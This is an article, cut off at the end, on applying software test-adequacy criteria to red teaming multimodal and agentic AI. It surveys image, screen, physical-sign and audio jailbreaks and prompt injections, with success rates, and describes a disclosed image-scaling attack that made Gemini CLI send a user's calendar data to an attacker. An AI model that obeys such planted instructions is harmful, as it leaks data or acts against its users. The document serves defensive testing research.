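# Test adequacy criteria for red teaming multimodal and agentic AI models

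## What a test adequacy criterion is and what a red team tests

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its failures before somebody else does, and a red-team campaign is a bounded set of such attacks. The US military used the term as early as the 1960s for teams that played the Soviet Union, and computer security later adopted it. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system".

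A test adequacy criterion is a rule for deciding whether a set of tests is sufficient, or a measure of how sufficient it is. Software engineers have worked on such rules since the 1970s, but red teams mostly don't use them. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, compared six publicly documented exercises and found no agreement on scope, structure or what counts as success. The AI company Anthropic released 38,961 attacks from one of the six. Some testers in that exercise had limited time and kept returning to the same risk area because harmful outputs were easy to get there. A large number of attacks can therefore leave whole risk areas untested.

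### The system under attack

A language model produces text in reply to an input called a prompt. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets it to produce what this training should make it refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker places text where the model will read it, such as in a web page or an email, and the model follows that text as an instruction against the wishes of its user or developer. The attacker in a jailbreak is normally the user, who is more often the victim in a prompt injection.

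Red teams usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacks, or of scenarios, in which a judge decided that the attacker had achieved the aim. The judge may be a program, another model or a person. The rate can differ greatly depending on whether the team counts attacks or scenarios. If a team runs twenty attacks in each of ten scenarios, and six of the 200 attacks succeed, spread over three scenarios, the rate is 3% by attack and 30% by scenario.

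An agent is a model that works in a loop with tools. The model writes a structured request, called a tool call, to do something such as search a mailbox. The surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then chooses its next step. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, call the record of this loop a trajectory. It often exceeds 40 steps when an agent resolves an issue in a software project. Many failures are visible only in the trajectory, not in the final answer. Each place where outside content reaches the model is an entry point, where an attacker can try to plant instructions. Some tools only read information, but action tools change something in the world, so a planted instruction can move money or files instead of only producing bad text.

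Many models also accept images and sound. Each kind of input is called a modality, and systems commonly handle non-text modalities in two ways. Some first transcribe the input, using a speech recogniser for recordings or a text-recognition program for writing in pictures, and pass only the text to the language model. Others use an encoder, a separate network that cuts an image into patches or sound into short slices and converts each piece into a list of numbers of the kind the model uses internally for words. The model then processes picture, sound and text as one sequence.

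When a system transcribes a recording for the language model, an attack hidden in the audio has to survive as words, and a text filter can inspect everything the model receives. When the system uses an audio encoder instead, there may be no text for a filter to inspect, and a suite of typed attacks doesn't test the encoder.

Take an invented office assistant as the running example for worked numbers.

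| Dimension | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Modality | text, images, audio | 3 |
| Entry point | chat message, email, web page | 3 |
| Tool | four that only read; four action tools (send email, pay invoice, share file, write to memory) | 8 |
| Conversation form | one turn, several turns, carried over in memory | 3 |

An attack is "carried over in memory" if the attacker plants it in one conversation and it takes effect in a later one. If each attack has one value from each row, there are 3 × 3 × 8 × 3 = 216 possible settings. In one of them, the attacker uses an image in an email to try to get a false invoice paid in a single turn.

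### From a theorem to a stopping rule

The theory of test adequacy began when Goodenough and Gerhart proved, in *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors in a program. Their proof depends on two properties of the criterion used to select tests, reliability and validity. Zhu, Hall and May restate these properties in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (1997), a survey of the field's first two decades. A criterion is reliable if, whenever a program passes one test set that satisfies the criterion, it passes every such set. It is valid if, for every error in a program, some test set that satisfies the criterion reveals that error.

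The theorem can be proved by contradiction. Suppose a program passes an adequate test set but still contains an error. Since the criterion is valid, the program must fail some other adequate set, but reliability means that a program that passes one adequate set passes them all. This is a contradiction, so the program contains no error.

Howden showed in 1976 that no computable criterion satisfies both requirements. Goodenough and Gerhart had already shown by example that exercising every statement of a program, or every path through it, is usually not enough for reliability. Researchers therefore turned to workable approximations.

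Zhu and colleagues distinguish two forms of these approximations, stopping rules and measurements. Both are functions C(p, s, t) of a program p, a specification s and a test set t. A stopping rule returns true or false, while a measurement returns a number between 0 and 1. Any measurement becomes a stopping rule once testers set a threshold r and agree to stop when C(p, s, t) ≥ r.

In practice, most measurements count coverage items, which are the things a criterion requires testers to exercise. For statement coverage, the items are the program's statements, and for branch coverage, they are the ways control can pass at each decision. For the office assistant, they might be its tools. A campaign that has attacked six of the eight tools has a tool coverage of 0.75, so a team with a threshold of 0.8 has to continue and can turn to the two remaining tools. The textbook chapter *Structural Testing*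 recommends using unmet items this way, since in practice they matter more as suggestions for further tests than as a verdict on whether testing is done.

In 1986, Elaine Weyuker proposed eleven axioms that any sensible stopping rule should satisfy. Under these axioms, every program must have some adequate test set, the rule must not always require exhaustive testing, and an empty test set is never adequate. Adding tests to an adequate set must also leave it adequate, a property called monotonicity.

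These are useful even though they look obvious, because attack success rate fails the last of them when it is treated as a measure of thoroughness. A campaign with 10 successes in 100 attacks has a rate of 10%. Adding 100 weak attacks that all fail lowers the rate to 5%, even though the larger campaign includes every attack in the smaller one. The rate measures how the system responded to the attacks the team happened to choose, not how well the team chose them.

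Under some of Weyuker's other axioms, adequately testing a program's components does not amount to adequately testing the program, or vice versa. Applied to red teaming, this means that a thorough campaign against a bare model does not establish the safety of an agent built on it. Critics such as Hamlet, and Zweben and Gourlay, doubted in 1989 that the axioms could help anyone choose a criterion, because most known criteria satisfy them.

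### Subsumption, and what full coverage leaves open

Criteria also differ in strictness. Criterion A subsumes criterion B if every test set that satisfies A also satisfies B. For the office assistant, "attack with each modality through each entry point" (nine pairs) subsumes "attack with each modality" (three items). Many pairs of criteria are incomparable, meaning that neither subsumes the other. Modality coverage and tool coverage are incomparable because a campaign can reach all eight tools by typed chat alone, and it can use all three modalities against a single tool.

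A stricter criterion is not always a better one. Frankl and Weyuker proved in 1993 that subsumption does not guarantee better fault detection. Zhu later showed, as Zhu and colleagues report, that whether it does depends on how testers work. If testers write tests without knowing the criterion, and somebody else uses it only to decide when they can stop, tests that meet the subsuming criterion do detect faults at least as well, though more of them are needed. If testers write tests to satisfy the criterion, as a red team does when it has to meet one the developer has published, the guarantee no longer holds. For the office assistant, nine half-hearted attacks, one for each pair, satisfy the stricter rule, while three good ones satisfy only the weaker rule and may well find more faults.

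A test suite can reach full coverage and still miss faults. Dijkstra remarked in 1972 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. This applies to coverage because each coverage item stands for many inputs, and a test tries only one of them. For example, a statement that divides by x fails only when x is zero. A test with x = 2 executes the statement, so the coverage tool marks it as covered even though the test missed the fault.

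There is a simple formula for the size of this gap. Divide the possible inputs into k groups, let θᵢ be the fraction of inputs in group i that expose a fault, and draw one test at random from each group. The chance that the complete set exposes anything is

1 − (1 − θ₁)(1 − θ₂)…(1 − θₖ).

If 5% of attacks aimed at the office assistant's invoice tool succeed and all other attacks fail, eight attacks, one for each tool, achieve full tool coverage but have a 5% chance of finding the weakness. In the other 95% of cases, the team truthfully reports complete coverage and no failures.

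### How well coverage predicts fault detection

Coverage could still be a useful predictor if test suites with more of it tended to catch more faults. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, checked this on five open-source Java programs of about 80,000 to 724,000 lines. From the tests each program's developers had written, they drew 1,000 random suites of each size, 31,000 in total. The sizes were 3, 10, 30, 100 and so on, up to 3,000 tests where there were enough. They measured three kinds of code coverage for every suite, from statement coverage to a stricter kind similar to the one US aviation rules prescribe for the most critical software. They measured effectiveness by mutation analysis, which involves planting small artificial faults in the programs and counting the share that each suite detects.

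They compared coverage and effectiveness with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 when both rank the suites in the same order and near 0 when the rankings are unrelated. Across suites of all sizes, the correlation between coverage and the share of planted faults detected was between 0.79 and 0.95. But a larger suite tends to cover more code and detect more faults simply because it is larger, and among suites of equal size the correlation always fell. It fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, a library for handling Microsoft documents, and from above 0.80 to practically zero for Joda Time, a library for dates. The more demanding kinds of coverage predicted effectiveness no better than statement coverage.

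Inozemtseva and Holmes also calculated a second score, the share of faults a suite detected among those in code it actually ran. Among suites of equal size, this score's correlation with coverage was generally low. For the database program HSQLDB it was negative (−0.35) even before any control for size, because the broader suites ran a lot of code and caught few of the faults in it. They concluded that low coverage is a warning sign but high coverage is not evidence of a good suite. They acknowledge that they counted a planted fault as undetectable whenever the developers' full suite missed it, which removed up to 35% of the faults in one program. They also note that few of their random suites reached very high coverage, where some earlier studies had found a relationship between coverage and fault detection.

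Gopinath and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), a paper at the same conference. They analysed the existing test suites of 250 Java projects, whereas Inozemtseva and Holmes had sampled thousands of suites from each of five projects. Statement coverage best predicted the detection of planted faults, and adding suite size to the model did not improve the prediction. Inozemtseva and Holmes were unconvinced, because size and coverage are so strongly correlated that adding one to a model that already includes the other explains little more.

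Six years later, in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), including Holmes, used that same overlap to argue against fixing suite size. They argued that developers do not set out to write exactly thirty tests, and that when two variables move together, fixing one necessarily weakens the other's correlation with anything else. A drop in correlation at fixed size therefore cannot show that size was the real cause. They also objected that a correlation with a yes-or-no outcome cannot reach 1, and that its ceiling is only 0.58 when one suite in ten finds the fault. This objection is more serious for later studies, which scored each suite on whether it found one real fault, than for Inozemtseva and Holmes, who scored suites on the share they found of thousands of planted faults.

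Chen and colleagues then compared coverage-guided test sets with random sets of the same size, which they thought was the comparison developers needed. For each of 231 real faults, they built the coverage-guided sets by repeatedly adding a test that increased coverage. These sets were more likely, on average, to detect the fault than the random ones. Once there were no coverage items left to target, it helped to keep adding tests that targeted planted faults.

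The two results are compatible because coverage is a good guide for choosing the next test but a poor measure of a finished suite's quality. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026), a study of software written by AI agents, still cites the 2014 experiment for the view that coverage is a weak proxy for fault detection. The warning about size probably applies to red teams too. A campaign with wider coverage will often include more attacks, so comparing two campaigns by their coverage means little unless they took about the same effort.

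### Three questions in one word

*Coverage and its Discontents* (Groce, Alipour and Gopinath, 2014) puts "Can I stop testing?" first among five questions that people ask of a test suite. Answering it requires knowing whether a test exercised the item, whether anyone would have noticed a fault there, and how much is left to find. The word "adequate" conflates these three separate questions.

Coverage measures show only whether a test exercised an item. HSQLDB's broad test suites had high coverage but missed most of the faults they encountered. The same can easily happen to a red team. Suppose a recording sent by email gets the office assistant to share a confidential file with an outsider, while the assistant's reply to the user correctly summarizes the recording. A judge who reads only the reply will record a failed attack, so the campaign will miss a serious failure it produced, even though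 it exercised audio, email and the file-sharing tool.

This judgement is hard for agents even when the whole trajectory is available. Huo and colleagues point out that the same request may have many acceptable answers, so there is often no fixed output to compare with. Planting faults is one way to check whether tests would detect a failure. Sion and April seeded 46 faults in three software services and found that tests written by the AI agent that built the services caught fewer of them than tests written by a second agent that had not seen the builder's work. The builder's programs were correct, but its tests covered only what it had thought of.

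How much is left is the hardest of the three, because the full set of faults in a program is usually unknowable, as Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) observe in *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* Practice is not fully settled in other safety-critical fields either. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a meeting with a company whose automated attack tool helps to certify medical devices. The certification scheme specified neither how much testing was sufficient nor how much residual risk was allowable, where residual risk is the estimated chance that further testing or use would reveal a failure not yet seen. Individual security researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience.

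### What changes when the program is a model

Adequacy criteria were first developed for programs, which have statements, branches and paths that testers can list. A neural network also has source code, but nearly every prompt runs nearly all of it, because the network's behaviour depends on learned numbers rather than on branches in the code. A single greeting can bring statement coverage close to 100%. Testers therefore need a different list of items to cover. Some lists are short and closed, such as the office assistant's eight tools, which its developer can look up. A list of attack techniques is never complete because people keep inventing new ones, so full coverage means only that the team tried every technique it had listed.

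Randomness causes a different problem. The same attack on a model may fail nine times and succeed the tenth, whereas the classical definition assumes that running a test set t once is enough. With the 5% weakness in the invoice tool, a team needs about 60 independent attempts on that tool for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, so one attempt is far too few. Böhme separates tests whose outcome varies by chance alone, which ordinary statistics can handle, from tests whose outcome varies because something in the system has changed between runs, and recommends restoring the exact same state before each run. This advice matters for an assistant that can write to its own memory, because one attack may alter the conditions for the next. But a team that wants to test attacks carried over in memory has to leave the memory in place.

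Reliability theory weights the failure rate of each group of inputs by how often those inputs occur, and the resulting average can understate the danger from an attacker. If attacks fell evenly on the office assistant's eight tools, about 0.6% would succeed. An attacker who has found the weak spot sends every attack to the invoice tool and succeeds 5% of the time, eight times the average rate. Zhu and colleagues report a result by Tsoukalas and others for ordinary software in which no failure has yet appeared. Tests should be divided among the groups in proportion to the damage a failure would cause times the probability of such an input, rather than equally. Under attack, the attacker chooses those probabilities, so damage is the steadier guide, and paying invoices warrants many more attempts than a tool that only reads public pages.

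A team also cannot assume that untested attacks will behave like similar tested ones. An engineer can load a bridge at a few critical points and predict how the rest will behave, because physical behaviour is continuous. Rushby argued in 1992 that software lacks this continuity and so gives little ground for extrapolating from tested to untested cases. Böhme answers that newer statistical methods do not require continuity. That is a fair reply when tests keep coming from the same source, but it does not cover a new source, such as an attacker with a new method.

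Huo and colleagues found in 2026 that no widely accepted adequacy standard exists for testing agents. Practitioners rely on project-specific judgements, such as covering known edge cases, sampling trajectories or setting a tolerable failure rate, which makes testing hard to compare across projects. Security also gets little attention, since only about 7–8% of tests in open-source agent projects address security, performance, privacy or similar requirements. Huo and colleagues suggest coverage of tool-use patterns, trajectories, memory states and side effects on the environment as candidate standards, but say any such measure must allow for repeated runs that turn out differently.

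## Image and screen attacks that text tests miss

A red team that sends the office assistant only typed attacks covers one of its three modalities. This gap matters because models don't always refuse the same requests in pictures as in text, though some come close for some attacks, and because attackers can do things with a picture that have no typed equivalent. Image attacks on vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, fall into five groups, and a text-only test suite misses each group for a different reason.

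### Words shown in a picture

The simplest of these attacks presents text as a picture, which a filter that reads only typed input never inspects. Gong and colleagues demonstrated the method in 2023 with FigStep, and Liu and colleagues followed in 2024 with MM-SafetyBench, a set of harmful requests paired with relevant images. FigStep succeeded 82.5% of the time across six open-source models, and MM-SafetyBench's images raised the success rate from 5% to as much as 77% (cited in Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, *Reading Between the Pixels*, 2026).

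Some newer models resist FigStep and MM-SafetyBench much better. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on six models and counted a success if any of five attempts worked. FigStep's success rate was 3.8% on GPT-5.2 and 10.1% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but 45.9% on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 49.1% on Qwen3-VL-235B. The rate for MM-SafetyBench images that combined a drawing with text ranged from 6.1% on GPT-5.2 to 60.8% on Qwen3-VL-32B.

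Typed text can be at least as effective an attack as a picture of the same text. Balakrishnan and colleagues sent 1,000 harmful prompts to four models, both as typed text and as pictures of that text in twelve font sizes. They turned off the separate filters around the three commercial models, so the results reflect the models' own training.

| Model | Typed text | Picture, at the most effective size |
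|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 85.0% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.9% | 48.2% |

Typed requests succeeded at least as often as pictures on every model, but the pictures may have succeeded on different requests, so image tests could still find failures that text tests miss. If a share T of the requests succeeds when typed and a share V succeeds as a picture, the share that succeeds only as a picture is between max(0, V − T) and min(V, 1 − T). For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this range is 0 to 21.6%, and finding the actual share requires comparing the results request by request.

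In one experiment, Azulay and colleagues encoded harmful requests in a simple cipher and presented them once in pictures and once in typed text. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with 40.9% of the requests in pictures and 10.7% in text, so at least 30% of the requests worked only as pictures. For each of the other five models, the two compliance rates were within about eight percentage points of each other.

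When Azulay and colleagues hid the requests in riddles instead, the result reversed. Typed riddles succeeded more often than visual ones on all five models with reported results for both, including Claude Haiku 4.5, where the rates were 39.6% for typed riddles and 13.8% for visual ones. A team therefore can't estimate a model's attack success rate for images by applying a fixed adjustment to its rate for text. Azulay and colleagues attribute the lower visual rates to ambiguity, noting that models misunderstood the visual riddles more often. Some attacks that fail today may therefore succeed once models get better at reading images.

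Filtering the model's output avoids part of this problem, because a harmful reply is text no matter what form the request took. In the same study, a small output classifier flagged most of the replies that complied with the visual cipher and rarely flagged refusals.

### Eighteen models under the same attacks

Most studies of image attacks use their own requests and definition of success, so their success rates are hard to compare. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) puts 13 attacks, 15 defences and 18 models into one framework. A language model wrote harmful requests for 50 categories in nine risk domains, phrased as questions, commands or statements, and an image generator made a matching picture for each. Jia and colleagues tested 16 of the models against eight attacks that need no access to a model's internals. They used the other two, the older open models MiniGPT-4 and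 LLaVA-1.5, for attacks that do need such access and for defences built into the model.

Their judge gives each reply three scores: harmfulness H from 1 to 10, alignment with the request A from 1 to 5, and level of detail D from 1 to 5. An attack succeeds only if H, A and D are all at least 3. This is stricter than the usual yes-or-no verdict, since a harmful but vague answer counts as a failed attack.

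The table gives success rates for three of the eight attacks on seven of the models. CS-DJ crowds the image with distracting sub-images, and MML hides the request across image and text.

| Model | FigStep | CS-DJ | MML |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.2% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o | 9.7% | 23.0% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.2% | 14.3% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.8% | 32.0% | 50.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 28.3% | 21.6% | 54.7% |
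| DeepSeek-VL2 | 44.5% | 25.6% | 0.3% |
| GLM-4.1V | 51.3% | 30.9% | 22.7% |

No single attack finds the most failures on every model. A team that used only FigStep would rate GPT-4o as fairly safe, and a team that used only MML would rate DeepSeek-VL2 as almost perfectly safe. DeepSeek-VL2's replies to MML averaged 1.19 out of 5 for alignment with the request, which suggests the model failed to decode the attack rather than refused it.

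The defences were just as uneven across attacks. Jia and colleagues added 13 of them to GPT-4o, one at a time. AdaShield-S, which adds safety instructions to the prompt, cut FigStep's success rate from 9.7% to 1.3% but MML's only from 56.6% to 37.9%. MLLM-Protector, which checks the model's reply, cut MML's rate to 0.3% but CS-DJ's only from 23.0% to 14.9%. On LLaVA-1.5, extra safety training with images stopped FigStep completely but made MML slightly more successful. Testing with only one kind of attack image could therefore make any of these defences look much better or worse than it is.

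Jia and colleagues report no rate on their benchmark for the same requests in plain text, so their results don't show how much the pictures added. They also contradict themselves about which phrasing is most effective, naming commands in the text and questions in a figure caption.

### Pixel changes that carry no words

An attacker can also change what a model does by altering an image's pixels so slightly that the picture still looks ordinary. Researchers first used such changes to make image classifiers mislabel pictures. In 2023 Bagdasaryan and colleagues used altered images and sounds to pass instructions to multimodal models. Qi and colleagues then showed that a single altered image could get a model to comply with many different harmful requests.

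This works because pixel values vary almost continuously, whereas text is made of separate units. An attacker who has a model's weights can calculate which small pixel changes make a chosen reply more likely. The resulting image contains no words, so a text-only test suite cannot include the attack.

Jia and colleagues ran five attacks of this kind on MiniGPT-4. The three that changed only the image succeeded 15.4%, 24.5% and 47.9% of the time, and the two that also adjusted the text succeeded 37.1% and 62.9% of the time. MiniGPT-4 dates from 2023 and its internals are public, so these rates are weak evidence of how a current closed model would fare.

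Newer work aims such images at web agents. *MIRAGE* (2026) assumes an attacker who can change only one legitimate region of a page, such as an advertising slot. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) lists three more pixel attacks and notes that they often need either access to the model's internals or a stand-in model to practise on. The developer has both, but an outside red team may have neither. Two red teams can therefore both list "altered images" as covered when only one could attack the actual model.

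### Content that appears when software shrinks an image

Many products shrink large images before the model receives them. Shrinking merges several pixels into one, and some pixels affect the result more than others. An attacker can exploit this to make a picture that looks harmless at full size but shows an instruction once shrunk. Researchers already knew of such attacks on older computer-vision systems by 2020, when Quiring and colleagues published a defence.

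*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), a disclosure by the security company Trail of Bits, applies the method to AI assistants. The company's researchers uploaded an innocent-looking image to Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line assistant, and an instruction hidden in the image made the assistant send the user's calendar data to an attacker's email address. The calendar connection approved every tool call automatically, so nobody had to confirm the transfer. The attack also worked on Gemini's web interface, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone and the Genspark agent. Vertex AI Studio showed the user the full-size image while the model received a scaled-down version. The disclosure gives no success rates.

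Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, used 300 images to test whether shrinking an image leads GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash to report words hidden in it. They counted an attack as successful only if the model reported the words in the shrunken image but not in the full-size one. The average success rate was 58.75% when they reduced the image to an eighth of its width, 17.7% at a quarter, and 5.6% at about two thirds. They chose the reduction to an eighth as a stress test and do not assume that deployed products shrink images that far.

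An agent can also read a hidden instruction without obeying it. When Zhao and colleagues placed the images on web pages, an agent running Gemini 3 Flash reported the hidden words in 67.7% of cases but took a relevant harmful action in only 4.0%, compared with 2.3% at baseline. For GPT-4o, the action rate was 3.7%, compared with 1.7% at baseline. *Chameleon* (2025) reports 84.5% on Gemini 2.5 Flash for an attack that adjusts the image after each response, and 32.1% for fixed images. Its set-up was different, so these figures do not contradict Zhao and colleagues' low action rates.

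In these attacks, the software around the model determines what the model sees, so testing the model directly with full-size images can miss an instruction that is exposed when a product built on the same model shrinks the file. Ordinary image clean-up does not replace testing this step. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues tried five generic treatments, including blurring and compression, and the attack's success rate stayed between 67% and 69%, compared with 68% without them. A detector that compared the text legible at several sizes did better, cutting the success rate from 61.4% to 24.3% without rejecting any of 70 clean images.

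### Text and pop-ups on screens

Attackers can use what appears on screen to manipulate agents that operate computers for their users. Zhang and colleagues distinguish computer-use agents, which receive only screenshots, from browser-use agents, which also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields taken from its HTML code. Early work in 2024 showed that conspicuous pop-ups could distract such agents into clicking whatever the attacker had placed there.

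*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether eight agents completed an attacker's whole task, such as leaking a file, and not just a single click. Its 306 test cases ran on copies of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a messenger and an email client. A browser-use agent running GPT-5 completed the attacker's task in 96.5% of the Amazon cases and 50.0% of the email cases. For a computer-use agent running Claude Sonnet 3.7, the figures were 31.7% and 37.2%. The computer-use agents also had Anthropic's built-in defences and faced different tasks, so the gap does not prove that screenshots are safer than HTML.

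The user's request also mattered. On the email platform, an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 96.7% of cases when the user asked it to reply to emails, but in only 16.7% when the user asked for a summary. Cao and colleagues suggest that an instruction to send something is more plausible when the agent is already writing messages.

Pop-up attacks can seem contrived, since most attackers cannot put a pop-up on somebody else's website. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) therefore limits attackers to ordinary text in places where anyone can write, such as forum posts, chat messages and shared files. It combines nine user tasks with 24 attacker goals and tests each pairing in four variants, for 864 cases. When agents started directly in front of the planted text, the attack succeeded 42.9% of the time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 7.6% against OpenAI's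 Operator. When agents had to navigate to the text themselves, the rates were 83% for Claude 4.5 Opus and 50% for Claude 4.6 Opus, which had stronger defences. A suite of typed prompts could include every word of these attacks but would lack the screen, the route to the planted text and a computer on which the agent could do damage.

In other screen attacks, the visible words are harmless. Zhang and colleagues made pop-ups that resemble routine notices, such as a request to sign in again, and put the malicious destination only in the link behind the button. They ran each type of agent three times on each of 180 such pages, using Qwen3-VL-8B. Without a defence, the browser-use agent completed the harmful step in 89.3% of runs and the computer-use agent in 92.0%. A test suite of suspicious typed instructions does not cover this attack, because the same notice would be normal on a legitimate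 page.

Attackers can also use words that a person is unlikely to notice. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (Chaikin and Sahib, October 2025) disclosed a flaw in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Comet's users can take a screenshot of a page and ask the assistant about it. Text in a colour close to the background was almost invisible to the user, but the assistant read it and followed it as a command. The attack bypassed checks on typed input because the instruction arrived inside an image. Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a rival browser. They demonstrated the attack but did not measure how often it works.

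### Signs in the physical world

Attacks on physical signs also began with classifiers. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on a stop sign that caused a classifier to label it a speed-limit sign. A vision-language model reads signs for their meaning, so an attacker can write an instruction on one.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested misleading signs on agents for driving, emergency drone landing and aerial object tracking, and on a real robotic vehicle. Their signs consistently worked better than earlier attacks. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) extends the approach to planning software for robot arms.

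A robot cannot ignore all writing, because some signs are there to protect people. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a robot arm controlled by GPT-4o. When a user asked it to put a toy rabbit in a box, the agent ignored a handwritten warning that the paint was still wet. In another trial, it refused a legitimate request because of a few words in a nearby artwork. These cases show that a test suite needs signs the robot should obey as well as signs it should ignore, because a robot that cannot read would get a perfect score if every sign were an attack. Two staged cases are not enough to estimate a failure rate.

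The results of physical tests also depend on the camera's view. Balakrishnan and colleagues digitally distorted pictures of text rather than photographing real signs. Turning the text by 30 degrees cut the attack's success rate on Mistral Large 3 from 74.5% to 37.7% but left the rate on GPT-4o unchanged at about 6%. Heavy blur cut the rate on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 18.0% to 0.7%. A sign that fails from one position may therefore work from another, so testing one view does not cover the others. With video, when the sign appears and how long it stays in view would also matter, though Azulay and colleagues leave video to future work.

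### Coverage items for visual input

These cases imply four kinds of coverage item. Modality alone is too coarse, because one large, clear picture of text would be enough to cover "image".

| Kind of item | Values to cover | Difference it can make |
|---|---|---|
| Modality | text, image, video | Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with 10.7% of typed and 40.9% of visual cipher requests (Azulay and colleagues) |
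| Rendering | clear words, faint or distorted words, symbols or scenes, altered pixels | Mistral Large 3 complied with 74.5% of upright and 37.7% of tilted text (Balakrishnan and colleagues) |
| Processing step | full size, shrunk, converted to text | Four models read 58.75% of hidden texts after extreme shrinking and 5.6% after mild shrinking (Zhao and colleagues) |
| Entry point | chat message, email, web page, camera view | Claude Sonnet 3.5 completed no attacks on the news site and 44.9% by email (Cao and colleagues) |

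Testers can list every modality, every processing step and every entry point of an office assistant, but a robot's camera can pick up writing almost anywhere. No list of renderings or attack techniques is ever complete. Cao and colleagues gave the agent a different user task on each platform, so their entry-point figures mix the effect of the entry point with that of the task.

A screenshot of an email is hard to classify on this list because it could count as image coverage, email coverage or both. How it should be counted depends on the path the content took, since each path has its own safeguards.

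| How the email reaches the model | Modality covered | Entry point covered |
|---|---|---|
| The mail tool passes on the email's text | text | email |
| The agent opens the mail program and takes a screenshot | image | email |
| The user pastes a screenshot of the email into the chat | image | chat message |
| The agent receives a screenshot and the page's text together | text, and image only if the attack's words are missing from the page's text | email |

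A test in which an agent takes a screenshot of its own mail program counts toward both image and email coverage. A pasted screenshot of an email does not count toward email coverage, even if an attacker wrote the email, because the content never passed through the mail tool. Such a test does not exercise any filter on incoming mail or any label marking it as untrusted.

When an agent receives both a screenshot and the page's text, testers cannot tell from a successful attack which one the agent got the instruction from. Cao and colleagues' browser-use results have this ambiguity because their planted instructions appeared both on screen and in the HTML. Zhang and colleagues avoided it by making the planted words visible to their browser-use agent only in the screenshot.

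## Audio attacks and whether text tests can stand in for them

A text-to-speech program can turn any typed attack into a recording, so a team with a good text suite can produce audio tests with little extra work. According to GPT-4o's 2024 system card, OpenAI converted existing text evaluations to speech and usually scored only the words of the reply. A team might even skip the recordings, assuming that the model will treat a spoken request like a typed one. Whether skipping them is safe depends on what audio attacks can do that typed ones can't.

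### Speaking a text attack aloud

*JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models on 246 harmful requests, both typed and in a synthetic voice. On average, the models complied with 17.0% of the typed requests and 21.5% of the spoken ones, but the difference varied widely between models. LLaMA-Omni complied with 9.6% of typed and 58.9% of spoken requests, while the rates for Qwen2-Audio were 6.9% and 7.3%. SpeechGPT and Spirit LM complied more often with typed requests, which Peng and colleagues attribute to the two models' poor understanding of speech.

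*RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) used real voices instead. Volunteers read harmful statements and requests aloud in five languages and typed a short follow-up question for each. Across eight models, speech drew the most unsafe or borderline answers, between 10% and 44% depending on the model. The commercial models did best, with clearly unsafe answers in at most 3.1% of all tests. GPT-realtime-2 was the safest overall, but 9.9% of its answers were what *RedVox* calls "safe by accident", harmless only because the model had misunderstood the request. As with the misread visual riddles, better models may understand some of these requests and answer them unsafely.

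Attackers can also frame a spoken request as a story, as they do in text. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-source models on 100 harmful requests in audio alone. Plain requests succeeded 7.1% of the time, directly spoken jailbreak prompts 17.6%, and requests framed as fiction or role-play 37.6%. A filter on the incoming audio cut the success rate to 0.4% for the direct jailbreak prompts, but only to 16.2% for fiction and role-play.

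### Changing the voice, the language or the background

An attacker can keep a request the same and change how it sounds. Feng and colleagues tried up to 20 versions of each request, varying accent, emotion, age, gender, speed and language, and at least one version worked for 45.8% of requests. A single plain recording worked for 7.1%, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because twenty tries have more chances to succeed than one. Twenty versions made with ordinary audio processing, such as pitch changes or added noise, reached only 22.3%, so the choice of voice seems to matter beyond the number of tries. The audio filter barely helped against the voice changes, lowering their success rate only to 44.1%. A cautionary system prompt lowered it to 9.8% but raised refusals of harmless requests from 17.1% to 46.1%.

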